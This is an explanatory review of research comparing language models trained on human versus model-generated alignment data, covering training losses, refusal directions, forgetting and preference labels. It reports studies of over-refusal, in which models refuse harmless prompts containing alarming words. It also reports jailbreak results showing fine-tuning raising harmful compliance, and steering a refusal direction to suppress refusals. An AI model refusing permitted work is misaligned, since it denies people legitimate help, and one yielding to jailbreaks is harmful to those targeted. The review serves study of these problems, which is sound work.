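# Do models trained on model-generated alignment data learn the same internal strategies as models trained on human data?

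## What is being compared, and what counts as an internal strategy?

Large language models learn in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer a question or refuse a dangerous request. Post-training teaches it to do both using a much smaller amount of material, called alignment data, which consists of example answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, and sometimes documents that describe how the model should act.

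People once produced nearly all alignment data. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), that changed with the GPT-4 generation of models, which could write and judge answers well enough to stand in for paid annotators. Lambert estimates that a preference judgment costs a dollar or more from a person and less than a cent from a model. Models now write most example answers, but the leading laboratories still pay for human preference judgments and treat them as a competitive advantage.

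Test scores alone cannot show whether replacing human alignment data with model-generated data matters. Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and the difference may only show up on unfamiliar inputs.

### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

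$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D$ for the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over it. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives token $y_t$ after the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens of the answer, $y_{<t}$. A training step runs the prompt and answer through the model, takes the probability of each token in the answer, adds up the negative logarithms to get the loss, and adjusts $\theta$ slightly to reduce it. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the tokens the model found least likely affect the update most. The loss leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

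The formula is the same whoever wrote $y$. Lambert gives the same expression for distillation, where a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs, with the teacher's text as $y$. But the target of training depends on the writer. The average loss equals the writer's own unpredictability, which is fixed, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over answers is from the writer's. Lowering the loss therefore moves the model towards the writer's way of answering, whether the writer is a crowd of contractors or a single teacher model.

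Preference training usually starts where SFT ends. The model writes two answers to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and training shifts probability towards the pick. In the original version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict the picks. They then train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, folded both stages into one loss, known as DPO:

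$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\,(h_w - h_l))\big], \qquad h_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the other is $y_l$, and the average is over all pairs in the dataset $D$. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $h_w$ and $h_l$ measure how much training has raised or lowered the log-probability of each answer. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

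Under the RLHF objective, the best possible model satisfies $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ can't be computed in practice, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of preferences, makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels.

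At the start of training, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are both 0, and the loss on every pair is 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has raised the log-probability of $y_w$ by 5 and lowered that of $y_l$ by 5. The loss on that pair is then 0.31, and the pair's weight in the next update has dropped from 0.50 to 0.27. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

In DPO, the label only determines which answer counts as $y_w$. If a human and an AI labeller judge the same pairs of answers, every pair they agree on gives the same training example, so any difference between the two resulting models has to come from the pairs they disagree on. In SFT, a person and a model almost never write the same long answer token for token, so nearly every example differs. On this basis alone, one would expect changing the source to alter the training signal more in SFT than in DPO, though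 a small number of DPO disagreements can still matter if they all lean the same way.

### Who writes what

Most datasets mix human and synthetic data. A person or a model may supply the prompt, the answers, the preference label or the principles behind the label. Even in the standard recipe described by Rafailov and colleagues, the model writes both answers and people supply only the labels.

PRISM, the running example in Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), records human preferences between model-written answers. One entry asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, named Jacob Zuma, GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the human rater preferred GPT-4's answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, uses model-written responses too, but replaces the human rater with a model. It collects four responses to each prompt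 from a pool of models, and GPT-4o scores each one from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, describes the early large-scale case, which is also the hardest to classify. People wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. A model that people had already trained to be helpful answered provocative prompts, then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. The revisions became SFT data. The resulting model then wrote pairs of answers, and a feedback model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. The team mixed these 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons with 135,296 human-labelled comparisons about helpfulness and used the mixture for reinforcement learning.

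| Data | Prompts | Answers | Preference labels | Principles | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Robots (instruction set) | people | people | none | none in the data | Lambert |
| PRISM | people | several models | people | none fixed in advance | Liu and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 preference data | people and models | several models | GPT-4o | four criteria set by researchers | *Tulu 3* |
| Constitutional AI | people and a model | a model | a model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | people | Bai and colleagues |

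In Constitutional AI, people wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts and a model wrote the other 140,335, or about three quarters. The answers and the harmlessness labels were also synthetic, but the principles and the helpfulness labels came from people. The model that wrote the revised answers had learned helpfulness from human labels.

Bai and colleagues included a comparison model whose harmlessness labels came from crowdworkers. Human raters found the AI-labelled model less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections, while models trained on the human labels often gave stock evasive replies. But the crowdworkers had picked the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasion, while the raters in the new test had instructions to mark evasion down. The two models also started reinforcement learning from different points. The difference in results could therefore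 reflect the source of the labels, the instructions, or the starting model. The team did not look inside either model, so the result only describes their behaviour.

### Features, shortcuts and strategies

Looking inside a model means examining its activity, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. A feature is a pattern in that activity that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input or output. It is often a direction, which is a particular combination of the numbers that grows when the property is present.

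Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, isolated one such direction in each of eight released models. They appended words to 96 prompts, using 24 pairs of an alarming word and a neutral one, such as "bomb" and "garden". They recorded the model's activity just before it began its answer, subtracted the activity for the neutral word from the activity for the alarming one, and averaged the differences. Adding the averaged direction to a model's activity raised its refusal rate and subtracting it lowered the rate, by more than random directions did, which is causal evidence that the direction affects refusal.

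In harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused, swapping one loaded word for an innocuous synonym cut refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while swapping an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. So the wording accounts for some of these refusals, though only a small part in some models. The experiment did not vary the training data, so it is relevant to the comparison between human and model-generated data only as an example of a method.

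An internal strategy is the set of features a model relies on for a decision and how it combines them, as shown by interventions of this kind. A shortcut is a strategy that relies on a correlated cue, so it works on the training data but fails where the correlation breaks. Researchers can find candidate features with tools such as probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activity, and crosscoders, which pick out features across two models at once. But finding a feature does not establish that the model uses it.

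Two models can be "the same" in three senses. They may give the same outputs on ordinary prompts, they may have similar internal activity, or they may show the same causal reliance, meaning that intervening on a given feature changes both models' decisions in the same way. A claim that two models learned the same internal strategy requires evidence of the same causal reliance, which matching outputs and similar activity do not establish.

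Even very simple networks can produce the same outputs with different internal activity. A network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as one that multiplies by 3 and then by 2, but the number in the middle differs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that deep linear networks, which are chains of matrix multiplications, can have identical input–output behaviour and the lowest possible error but different internal representations. These differences affect what a linear decoder can read from the representations and how the networks respond to noise. Some of them are only a change of units, as in the 2-and-3 example, and wouldn't count as a different strategy. A measured difference in activity is therefore not enough to show that two models use different strategies.

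Similar activity is a stronger condition than matching on one task, since two models that match on a task may have discarded different irrelevant details. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats similar activity as the limiting case in which each model's activity preserves everything about the input, which guarantees similarity on every task that depends on the input alone. But the guarantee is about what someone could read out of the activity, and doesn't cover how each model uses that information. Two models with nearly the same activity might both represent "this request would hurt someone" and "this request contains an alarming word", while one bases refusals on the harm and the other on the word. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds that connect similarity of representations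 to whether two networks share an interpretation, meaning a description of how they compute their answers. Similar activity is therefore evidence about strategy, but how strong it is depends on the assumptions and on how much detail the interpretation leaves out.

### Two models that refuse the same hundred requests

Suppose two models refuse the same 100 harmful requests. One refuses because the requested act would hurt someone, and the other refuses because the request contains an alarming word. All 100 requests happen to contain such a word, so both strategies produce 100 refusals. The test therefore can't show which model uses which strategy, and adding more requests of the same kind wouldn't help.

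A new prompt can distinguish them if it is harmful or contains alarming words, but not both. The two "blow up" questions below are from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026).

| New prompt | Harmful? | Alarming words? | Harm-based model | Word-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I blow up a house? | yes | yes | refuses | refuses |
| How do I blow up a balloon? | no | yes | answers | refuses |
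| How do I talk my confused grandmother into signing over her house? | yes | no | refuses | answers |
| How do I bake bread? | no | no | answers | answers |

Only the balloon and grandmother prompts distinguish the model that refuses because of alarming words from the one that refuses because of harm. An intervention can distinguish them without new prompts. If we subtract the alarming-word direction from both models' activations while they process the original 100 requests, the word-based model stops refusing and the harm-based model still refuses. Real models are likely to combine the two cues, so it is more useful to measure how much refusal changes when each cue changes alone.

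Kim and Kim came close to building this pair. They fine-tuned copies of the same base models on the same 256 safety prompts and varied only the answers. One set of answers opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, while the other gave only the reason. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, both versions complied with 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. On XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the reason-only model answered 71% and the stock-refusal model 39%. The two models matched less closely on a second set of harmful requests, where the reason-only model complied with 6% and the stock-refusal model with 2%.

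They then measured which words in a prompt most influenced the start of the response, and inspected the results by hand for 79 XSTest-Safe prompts. The stock-refusal model depended mainly on risky words in 48 cases and on uninformative ones in 24, while the reason-only model depended on meaningful parts of the request in 78. This method goes beyond comparing outputs, but it changes the input rather than internal features, so it doesn't establish a strategy in the full sense. The study also has no human-data arm, since a Llama model prepared all the versions of the answers.

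The difference seems to come partly from answers opening the same way. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason-only answer, the share of look-alikes answered fell from 71% to 44%, though the phrase has nothing to do with safety. With fifteen differently worded refusals, the share was 55%, higher than with one fixed wording. In another test, they added the stock refusal only where the training prompt contained a chosen keyword. With "shoot" as the keyword, the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions instead of 88%. The effect was not always limited to questions containing the keyword, since the share of harmless "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 42% even when the keyword was some other word.

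Safety-trained models may refuse harmless prompts that resemble toxic ones because a training step on one prompt also changes the model's response to prompts it processes similarly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured this coupling during safety training and found it was high between toxic prompts and their harmless look-alikes. Safety training blocked over 90% of attacks on two models, but refusals of the look-alikes rose above 20%. Harmful training prompts also contain ordinary phrasing, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that the benign requests models refused were closer to this phrasing in the models' internal activity than the ones they answered. Both studies examine shortcuts within safety-trained models, but they don't compare human data with model-generated data.

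### Why the difference matters outside the training data

The word-based model is wrong exactly when a prompt is harmful but mildly worded, or harmless but alarmingly worded, so its error rate equals the share of such prompts. If they make up 2% of a test set but 30% of real use, the model scores 98% on the test, nearly as well as the harm-based model, and then fails on 30% of real prompts, while the harm-based model's accuracy stays the same. Such a shift could easily happen, because pharmacists ask about overdoses, pest controllers ask about killing things, and people with bad intentions have good reason to choose mild words. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the same correlation between harm and alarming words, so making it larger only measures the 2% error rate more precisely.

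Whether the source of alignment data can push a model towards one strategy or the other therefore depends on which cues occur together in the data. Kim and Kim shifted their models substantially by changing the form of 256 answers while keeping the harmful requests the same. Replacing human writers with a model changes the form of every answer in the set.

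## What changes when the example answers come from a model instead of a person?

Changing the writer changes an answer's length, vocabulary and layout all at once. Much of the difference shows up in one number, perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL}_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

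Perplexity is the exponential of the SFT loss per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model assigned every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 7 means its predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. The same text can have a low perplexity for one model and a high one for another.

### The same prompts with different writers

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared the two kinds of data directly. They used Dolly, a set of about 15,000 prompts with answers written by people, and set aside a tenth of it for testing. One training set kept the human answers. In each single-source set, one Llama-3.1 model answered every prompt. In each multi-source set, four models from different developers each answered a quarter of the prompts. Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1 on these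 sets with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They measured only the models' outputs, not their internal strategies.

Human answers averaged 79 tokens and model answers 243. The models also used fewer distinct words. Schaffelder and Gatt fitted curves for how vocabulary grows with the amount of text, and estimated that a million tokens, roughly the size of the human training set, would contain about 64,000 distinct words in the human answers and 43,000 in the 8B model's. The range of meanings hardly differed between human and model answers.

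The 8B model's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers from other models of similar size, and 7.04 on the human answers. This means the model assigned a typical token a probability of about 76% in its own text, 38% in other models' text, and 14% in human text. The 70B model showed the same order, with medians of 1.21, 2.11, and 5.44.

The table gives the results for the 8B model after fine-tuning. The second column is the perplexity of its answers under the original model, which measures how far they moved from what the original would have written. The last two columns give the share of responses that a Llama judge scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

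| Training answers | Perplexity of new answers | Self-preference | Harmful, plain requests | Harmful, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 1.30 | 0.258 | 1.3% | 38.0% |
| one model | 1.26 | 0.193 | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| four models | 1.38 | 0.159 | 2.1% | 59.4% |
| people | 2.68 | −0.013 | 47.2% | 54.5% |

Training on human data changed the model's answers much more than training on either kind of synthetic data. The same was true of the 70B model, where the perplexity of its answers rose from 1.20 to 2.41 after training on human data but stayed between 1.15 and 1.42 after training on synthetic data.

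Self-preference is the tendency of a model acting as a judge to favour its own text. To measure it, Schaffelder and Gatt asked each fine-tuned model to choose between pairs of news summaries, and subtracted its average preference for other models' summaries from its preference for Llama's. Fine-tuning on human data lowered the 8B model's score from 0.258 to about zero. But that model picked every source, including the human-written summaries, between 49% and 51% of the time. Choosing at random would produce the same result, so the model may have lost the ability to judge.

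The 70B result is better evidence because the model still had clear preferences after training on human data. It picked summaries by Qwen (a model family from Alibaba) in 68% of comparisons and human ones in 10%. Training on human data lowered its self-preference score from 0.238 to 0.060, while synthetic data only lowered it to between 0.115 and 0.179.

The safety results depend on the kind of request. On 886 plain harmful requests, human data raised the 8B model's rate of seriously harmful responses from 1.3% to 47.2%, and the 70B model's from 5.5% to 23.7%. Synthetic data barely changed either rate. Schaffelder and Gatt then added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. With these, the 8B model trained on synthetic data from a single source did worst, at 66.3%. The 70B model's rate rose from 14.1% to 48.4% after training on human data, and to between 21.9% and 64.1%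 after training on synthetic data, depending on which models wrote it.

Some of the harmful responses were useless. The human-tuned 8B model averaged 2.8 out of 5 for quality on the plain requests, against 4.9 for the single-source model. When asked how to steal from an office, the human-tuned model listed 52 nearly identical suggestions. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that it lost a thin layer of safety training because its outputs had shifted more. That would explain its harmful responses to plain requests, but not why the single-source model, whose answers had shifted least, was the most vulnerable to jailbreaks.

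Three features of the design make it hard to credit these differences to human authorship as such:

- Meta had already trained both starting models to follow instructions. Synthetic answers resemble the style they already had, while the human answers required a new one. A model fresh from pretraining might show a smaller gap.
- The single-source data for the 8B model came from the 8B model. That arm trains a model on its own outputs, so it can't separate text written by a model from text written by this model.
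- The human answers were a third as long. A model that learns to answer in a sentence or two may refuse less, or judge summaries worse, because of the brevity.

The multi-source arm helps a little with the second problem, since three quarters of its answers came from other models. Its results on plain requests stayed close to the original's, so self-written text isn't necessary to preserve refusals. But the other models' answers were also long, and most came from models that had their own safety training, so the text may carry those models' habits.

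### Why familiar text moves a model less

Each training step pushes up the logit of the token that actually comes next, which is the score the model turns into that token's probability. The strength of this push is 1 minus the probability the model gave the token. The 8B model typically gives a probability of 76% to tokens in its own text and 14% to tokens in human text, so the push is 0.24 for its own text and 0.86, more than three times as large, for human text.

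When the answers are random samples from the model itself, the pushes also cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The sum is always 1 because it runs over every possible answer. At the start, training a model on its own unselected samples doesn't move it in any direction on average, unless someone selects among the samples or changes how the model draws them. Schaffelder and Gatt drew their samples with settings that favour tokens the model already gives high probability. Training on these samples should make the model slightly more predictable, which fits the small fall in perplexity from 1.30 to 1.26. Repeating this over many generations is a separate problem.

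Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, made an early case that this familiarity affects performance. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 algebra problems with either human or GPT-4 solutions, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Its accuracy was 41% before training, 26% after training on the human solutions, and 55% after training on GPT-4's. Llama2-13B, however, scored about the same with either set.

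GPT-4's solutions were longer and more detailed than the human ones, so Ren and colleagues also had GPT-4 expand the human solutions step by step. The expanded solutions were longer than GPT-4's direct answers (484 tokens against 329), but Mistral reached only 22% on algebra after training on them, compared with 30% after training on the direct answers. Extra detail therefore doesn't explain the advantage. GPT-4 may still have written better solutions than the people did, in which case an effect of quality would be mistaken for an effect of familiarity.

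In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) compared human and model-written answers without using a stronger model to write them. They trained models on MBPP, a set of Python programming problems, using human solutions, the same solutions reworded by the model being trained, or that model's own correct solutions. A fourth version used the human solutions but excluded from the loss every token the model had given less than 40% probability, about a quarter of the tokens. The table shows the size of the weight update and the average relative change in scores on other tasks.

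| Training answers | Llama 3 8B: update size | Llama 3 8B: other tasks | Gemma 2 2B: update size | Gemma 2 2B: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human | 17.75 | −34.7% | 5.69 | −38.2% |
| human, reworded by the model | 7.31 | −5.3% | 5.78 | −3.2% |
| the model's own | 6.53 | +3.1% | 4.03 | −8.1% |
| human, surprising tokens left out | 0.55 | −0.2% | 0.45 | +0.4% |

The last row is the most informative for comparing sources. People wrote every token that counted towards the loss, and the models still kept their other abilities, so human authorship alone can't cause the damage.

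It is less clear that the surprising tokens cause the performance loss on other tasks. When Wu and colleagues left out a random quarter of the tokens, Gemma's performance loss on those tasks shrank from 38.2% to 8.6%. Leaving out the least surprising quarter shrank it to 7.9%. Dropping a quarter of the tokens gave more than three quarters of the benefit regardless of which ones were dropped, though dropping the surprising ones still worked best.

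The size of the update doesn't explain the results well either. For Llama 3, human data produced an update more than twice as large as either kind of model-written data. For Gemma, the reworded solutions produced a slightly larger update than the originals but did a twelfth of the damage. Wu and colleagues also restrained training on the human solutions until Llama's update was as small as in the masked version. With updates of almost the same size, about 0.54, one restrained run lost 11% on other tasks while the masked run gained 2%. The effect depends on which weights change and in which direction, as well as on how much they change.

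Training settings matter too. When Wu and colleagues reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 2e-5 to 1e-7, Llama 3's performance drop from training on the human solutions shrank from 34.7% to 1.6%, and its programming score improved slightly.

A model has little to learn from text it already predicts well. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model write new problems based on the ones where the student was least certain of its own answers. Students learned more per example from these than from randomly chosen ones. Training only on low-perplexity data may therefore preserve a model's existing behaviour because it teaches the model less.

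### On-policy data and forgetting

The text most familiar to a model is on-policy data, which the model itself writes during training. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses this data by having the model write several answers, scoring them with a checker, and raising the probability of the good ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared RL with SFT on maths, science and tool-use tasks, using a 3B Qwen model. At similar accuracy on the new task, RL left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o wrote the SFT answers for maths and science, so on those tasks the study compared a model's own text with another model's text and did not test human-written answers.

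Shenfeld and colleagues predicted forgetting from the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. This divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification network. In that network, measures of weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%.

Their theory gives a precise reason why someone else's correct answers move a model further than its own. Let $p$ be the starting model's distribution over answers to a prompt, $S$ the set of correct answers, and $p(S)$ the probability that the model answers correctly. For any writer whose answers are all correct, with distribution $q$,

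$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log p(S) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big)$$

The first term is the price of becoming correct. For a model that is right half the time, it is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The second term measures how differently the writer and the model phrase correct answers. It is zero if the training data consists of the model's own answers with the wrong ones removed, and positive for any other writer, human or not. (The empirical law uses the divergence in the opposite direction, but in the small network both directions predicted forgetting well.)

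The formula does not distinguish between answers from a person and answers from an unfamiliar model. It implies that SFT should cause little forgetting if the answers are close enough to the model's own. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the image network by computing the correct labels that required the least movement and training on them with ordinary SFT. The network forgot even less than it did with RL.

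A model can produce example answers by restating a demonstration in its own words. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put a worked example in the prompt, then trained the model to answer the same way without it. On a tool-use task, the KL divergence from the starting model was 1.26 nats for a model trained with ordinary SFT and 0.68 nats for the starting model with the example in its prompt. The training method reached higher accuracy than SFT on new tasks and caused less forgetting. However, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves that a closely related form of self-distillation generally moves a model further than the new task requires, because it trains the model to match the prompted model at each token rather than the nearest correct distribution.

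Training a model on answers that are familiar to it at the start doesn't always prevent forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama and Qwen models trained on a fixed set of their own correct answers, on answers from a larger Llama model, or with reinforcement learning (RL). After training on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 1B Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks with its own answers, 28.9 with the larger model's, and 0.3 with RL. Its own answers caused more forgetting than the larger model's even though they changed its output distribution less, as measured by KL divergence. Across all the runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. When Qwen models wrote fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting.

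A likely reason is that once training has changed the model, its old answers in a fixed dataset are no longer samples from its current distribution, so the training updates they produce stop cancelling out. SFT also has no built-in mechanism for preserving behaviour missing from the data. In a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the optimal solution for SFT on new data alone gives the old behaviour zero probability. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the data shows the old behaviour, the optimal solution gives it probability $\lambda$.

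*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that it matters who wrote the training text. Comparisons of SFT with RL change the loss and the feedback as well as the text, so the study varied who wrote the text and held everything else fixed, at each of two learning rates. A 1B Llama student learned from an 8B teacher on text written by either the student or the teacher. At the lower rate, average scores on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, they fell by 11 to 14 points, with only modest differences between the two kinds of text. However, training on its own text did help the student with harder versions of an arithmetic task.

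This experiment rules out a general advantage for on-policy text in distillation, but it leaves open whether a human writer's targets cause more forgetting than a model's. In both arms, the teacher supplied probabilities for all possible next tokens at each position, and the student learned to match them. The source of the text determined only which partial answers the student trained on. In ordinary SFT, the writer also determines the target token that follows each partial answer.

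Its point about learning rates does carry over, given what Wu and colleagues saw with human solutions. Chen and colleagues also found less forgetting at a lower rate, but their SFT models then learned less of the new task. Comparing data sources fairly therefore requires tuning the learning rate separately for each source and comparing models that learned the new task equally well. Changing the subject matter of the training data doesn't seem to be a simple fix. Using the same model and training method, *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent advantage in replacing legal training data with the general-purpose Tülu 3 set.

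### Does a smaller change preserve the old strategies?

Even if human data changes a model more than synthetic data does, the evidence only partly supports the conclusion that human data replaces the model's old internal strategies while synthetic data leaves them in place.

A small change to a model can guarantee that its old *performance* survives, if the change is measured on the old task's prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the drop in reward on an earlier task is limited by the KL divergence between the old and new models on that task's prompts, measured over partial answers written by the old model. A small divergence on the new task's prompts gives no such guarantee. For example, the single-source 8B model in Schaffelder and Gatt's study gave answers to Dolly prompts that were about as predictable to the original model as the original's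 own, but its rate of seriously harmful responses to harmful requests with jailbreaks rose from 38% to 66%.

Two models can also change by the same amount but keep different amounts of their earlier ability. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared an SFT model with a model distilled from it on-policy. By one measure of their outputs, both had moved almost equally far from the starting model, but the SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model kept 95%.

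Among these studies, only *RL's Razor* compares the trained models' internal activity with the starting model's. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through each model and checked whether paragraphs that produced similar activity in the starting model still did so after training. On a scale where 1 means each paragraph kept the same neighbours, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. This suggests that training a model on its own text leaves more of its internal organisation intact. But similar activity doesn't show that the models use it in the same way to produce their answers. The comparison is also weak evidence about human data, because the SFT answers for two of the three language tasks came from other models.

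If synthetic data does preserve a model's old strategies, that helps only when those strategies are good. A model that already refuses requests because they contain alarming words would probably keep doing so after training on its own answers, since nothing in them contradicts this shortcut. Unfamiliar human answers might break the shortcut, or they might break refusal altogether, as seems to have happened to the 8B model on plain requests.

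To find out, researchers would need to fine-tune copies of one model on the same prompts with at least three sets of answers: human answers, the same answers reworded by the model, and answers from an unfamiliar model that are as surprising as the human ones. The sets should match in length, and the copies should reach the same accuracy on the new task. Researchers would then find a feature that drives some decision in the starting model, such as the direction that represents alarming words and leads to some refusals, remove it from every copy, and measure how much the decisions change on both ordinary and unusual prompts.

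If the copy trained on human answers no longer relies on the feature but the copy trained on the reworded answers still does, the wording caused the difference, since the content was the same. If the copy trained on the unfamiliar model's answers also no longer relies on it, the likely cause is surprising text in general, whether a person or a model wrote it.

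## Do human and AI preference labels reward the same things?

Replacing a human labeller with a model matters only for pairs they would label differently. The most direct way to test how much these disagreements matter is to train one model on each set of labels and have people compare the two models' responses.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) compared human and AI preference labels using PaLM 2, a model family from 2023. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They took datasets in which people had already chosen between two summaries of a Reddit post or two answers from an AI assistant, and had a large PaLM 2 model label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, used each to train a copy of the same small model, and had human evaluators judge the outputs.

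| Human evaluators preferred | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| the AI-labelled model to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| the human-labelled model to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| the AI-labelled model to the human-labelled model | 50% | 52% |

The two kinds of label were statistically indistinguishable on both tasks. On a third task, on handling harmful conversations, evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless for the model trained on AI labels, 76% for the model trained on human labels, and 64% for the starting model.

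Both arms used the same prompts, answer pairs and starting model, so the comparison is much better controlled than the one in Constitutional AI. But each human label was a choice of one answer, while each AI label was a pair of probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, averaged over both orders of presentation. The AI-labelled reward model could therefore learn how close each decision was, which might explain part of the gap on harmlessness.

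A win rate of 50% also doesn't show that two models behave alike. One could win half the comparisons by being thorough while the other wins the rest by being concise. Lee and colleagues measured the quality of the outputs but didn't look inside the models, so their result leaves open how the models produced those outputs.

### What the same budget buys

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost instead of equal numbers of examples. They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30 and a fully synthetic pair at about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation, so $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. They trained Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each source, using SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on the pairs. An AI judge compared each trained model's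 answers with reference answers from a test set.

Synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending for helpfulness and the first $100 for summarisation. Win rates then levelled off or fell. When the budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 88% to 79%, and the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

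Human-labelled helpfulness data barely helped at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 pairs, it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human-labelled data never matched synthetic data. Price can't fully explain that result, because Qwen won only 53% of comparisons after training on 12,000 human-labelled pairs and did better after training on roughly 10,000 to 20,000 synthetic pairs, which cost a few hundred dollars.

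These "human" datasets differ in what people contributed. In HelpSteer3, the dataset behind the helpfulness result, AI assistants wrote the answers and human annotators compared them under written guidelines. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) also has AI-written answers with human labels. In the summarisation dataset, TL;DR, people compared pairs of summaries. Only the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) uses answers written by ordinary people. These are Reddit comments, and the labels come from Reddit votes.

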